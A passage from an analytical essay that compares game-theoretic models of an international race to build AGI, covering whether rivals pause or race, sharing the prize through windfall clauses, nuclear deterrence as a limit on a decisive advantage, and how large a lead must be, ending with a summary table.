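which is 16 in this example. If the prize, *A* − *B*, doubles from 80 to 160, the boundary rises to 32, and a shared cost of 25 is no longer enough.

### What happens if one side holds back?

The two papers reach different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about what a state gains by holding back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster, so holding back does not reduce the risk. Abraham and colleagues allow that the rival may also hold back, in which case both states avoid the harm.

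The shared cost disappears from Abraham and colleagues' model too once the rival accelerates. In the example, a country facing an accelerating rival gains 16 by accelerating as well, whether the cost is 10 or 25. Tan describes the difference as one of timing. Abraham and colleagues consider the choice before a race begins, while he considers a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is going as fast as it can.

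In Roussel and colleagues' model, holding back helps even if the rival races, because the careful state may still win. When one of two evenly matched states pauses, the risk of disaster falls from 15 to 12 percent. If the disaster is bad enough, even that small reduction is worth having, so both states pause whatever they expect of each other.

Tan's assumption is too strong for the race in 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their work while their rivals were close behind. In his example, both states would be better off if neither deployed, since they would then expect to lose nothing. But his assumption becomes more realistic near the end of a race. A government that believes its rival will deploy within days has no time to negotiate, and may be right to think that its own restraint would change nothing.

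Abraham and colleagues also find that the timing of AGI matters. In another version of their model, AGI may arrive in any year, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. In the first column of the table, accelerating alone gains a country 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, steady development by both countries removes the temptation to accelerate if it earns each of them about 0.7 a year more than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, steady development has to earn each of them 6 a year more. The prize therefore matters more the sooner AGI is likely to arrive. But steady development might not earn more at all, because a country that accelerates may also sell better products before AGI arrives.

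An agreement can survive a larger prize if cheating is discovered sooner. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures the value of winning an uncontrolled race relative to the value of keeping an agreement, which it sets at 1. Suppose such a race has a 20 percent chance of disaster, and both disaster and defeat are worth 0. If the rival notices a violation quickly, the cheater has only about a 50 percent chance of winning a race that avoids disaster, so cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if victory is worth more than 2.5. If the cheater can secretly build a long lead, that chance rises to 90 percent, and a victory worth 1.4 is enough.

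### Sharing the prize

Since only the prize drives deployment in Tan's model, he proposes dividing it. In his example, AGI is worth 50 and a state gains 30 by being first. If the winner must give its rival a quarter of the value, that gain falls to 10, and at a share of 37.5 percent it falls to zero. With an equal split, a state never gains by being first, however valuable AGI is, because it would bear the whole cost of deployment for the same reward as its rival.

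Tan also calculates the share that would keep a state from rushing to deploy until the expected benefits to both states together exceed the expected harm:

$$S^{*} = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}$$

This is 44 percent when each state would lose 200 in a disaster and 47 percent when each would lose 400, so a worse disaster requires a more equal division.

A treaty could do this through a windfall clause, which would require the winner to distribute much of what it earns from AGI. Tan would combine it with a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. In his model, the liability has to be twice the harm a disaster would do to each state, because it must reflect the harm to both. Nobody could post a deposit that large against human extinction, as he acknowledges, but it might be possible for smaller disasters. Even a deposit that was too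 small would discourage some reckless deployments.

Wealth is easier to share than power. Before the race ends, the eventual winner could give its rival shares in AI companies or a guaranteed supply of computing power. Half of a military advantage would be much harder to hand over. The commitment problem is also worst when the winner takes everything, which is when rivals most need to share.

A long lead can also remove the suicide region for a while. Tan points out that if reliable inspections show that the trailing side won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader no longer has to choose between going first and going second. In the first row of the table, the leader would then wait, because deploying has an expected loss of 10 and waiting has none. But the trailing side might also learn from the inspections that the leader is about to deploy, which could push it to release an unsafe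 system. Tan would therefore combine inspections with sharing, so that the trailing side has less to fear when it learns it is losing.

### The case for an enormous prize

The largest possible prize is a decisive strategic advantage that its holder could keep indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects arguments that AI could provide this. One is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness* and thinks superintelligence would leave older militaries "hopelessly outclassed" within a few years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state with the only superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

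Unlike the Aztecs, though, a country that is behind in AI may have nuclear weapons. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first. As Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nuclear attack on a country that could still retaliate would be suicidal. However good its AI is, the leading country has only limited influence over a rival that can still retaliate.

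AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that the country leading in AI could remove its rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI might make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. The leader could then quickly build what it needed to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched, and the rival, with weaker AI, would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

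### Why nuclear weapons may limit the prize

Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the prize would not be total, because the leader in an AI race could escape retaliation only by destroying almost every nuclear weapon at once or building an almost perfect defence. He thinks even a rival without AGI would have ways to prevent both.

A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines can't follow. They could also use printed tables of random codes to protect orders to their forces.

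Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably calculate the chance of success, because thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal. He also argues that there are some things it couldn't predict, such as the route a general chooses by tossing a coin in private.

A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and a desperate government could use similar methods to hide small nuclear weapons in its rival's cities. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences, apparently in part because it feared American progress on such defences.

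Even North Korea, with a tiny economy and 7 percent of the United States' population, is fairly safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Fearon, like Kroenig, sees a crisis between nuclear powers as a contest over which side will accept more risk, but he thinks the side that cares more may win even if it is much weaker. An economic boom caused by AGI would therefore not enable a country to conquer a nuclear rival.

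This would make the prize far less than total, but it could still be large. Fearon accepts that better targeting might let the first country with AGI seize territory that its rival doesn't consider vital. China, for example, might be able to disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Countries without nuclear weapons would have much less protection. A rich country could also gain a great deal from AGI without conquering anyone.

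Fearon and AI Frontiers disagree most about speed. Submarines in lakes and hidden warheads are fairly cheap, so a trailing state could probably put them in place before its rival rebuilt its armed forces. But it would have to start early, and some of these measures are dangerous. A nuclear weapon hidden in an American city could, if discovered, start the war it was meant to prevent. Fearon also admits that his argument fails if AGI can manipulate people well enough to control a country's leaders or generals.

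### How far ahead does the winner have to be?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different doubt about decisive advantages. If AI improves in small steps, as Mazarr expects, there may be no single step that is decisive. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. People who expect a decisive advantage often imagine a threshold that gives the first country to cross it power over everyone just behind.

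There are several reasons why such a large gap might never open. Military strength depends partly on how many drones and other weapons a country can build, and robotics has advanced slowly. Each improvement to the most advanced AI may cost more than the last, and copying, theft and sabotage could keep the gap small. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a powerful state determined to steal a model.

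AI that rapidly improves itself might still produce a large gap. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast progress would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would win the prize. They conclude that a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of racing believe, though they don't rule it out.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why the size of the prize matters. Two countries receive 3 each if neither races. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. If both race, they receive 1 each because of the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then reduce the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not bring dominance, which makes racing alone no better for a country than if neither raced.

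With these numbers, though, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. A cautious government might therefore race in case its rival does. If the reward for racing alone fell to 2, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do better by holding back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, but here two payoffs are tied, so a small change could put either one ahead. They also argue that a country's choice influences its rival's, so a government that races out of caution may lead its rival to race too.

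If a decisive advantage requires a long lead, the size of the prize depends on the gap. A country that finishes one month ahead may gain little, while one that finishes two years ahead may gain almost everything. Under the attack rule, the trailing side might then lose 50 if defeated in a close race and 150 if defeated by a clear leader. The gain from attacking would be 10 in the first case and 60 in the second. This strengthens the case that a lopsided race is more likely to lead to an attack. It also means that two governments in a close race could be rushing towards a prize that neither can win by finishing slightly ahead.

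### Which conclusions survive?

The table shows how the main conclusions change with the size of the prize. A small prize might be a few years of higher profits. A large prize leaves the loser poorer and weaker but still independent, perhaps because it has nuclear weapons. A total prize leaves the loser permanently at the winner's mercy. The table assumes that an AI disaster would be terrible but survivable. If a disaster would mean human extinction, states that understood this would have more reason for restraint at every size of prize.

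| Conclusion | Small prize | Large prize | Total prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals race harder than distant ones | Yes, but neither pair races very hard | Yes | Less clearly, because the trailing side may never give up |
| A lopsided race leads to more risk-taking with safety than a close one | No, both are fairly safe | Probably not, because a close race may be slightly riskier | Yes, if the trailing side still has a chance |
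| A clear leader can afford to slow down | Yes | Yes, if its rival can't catch up meanwhile | Only if it is almost certain to win anyway |
| The trailing side attacks a clear leader but not a close rival | No, it attacks neither | Yes | No, it may attack either |
| Rivals can pause together | Yes | Yes, if they trust each other | Only if both fear disaster much more than defeat |
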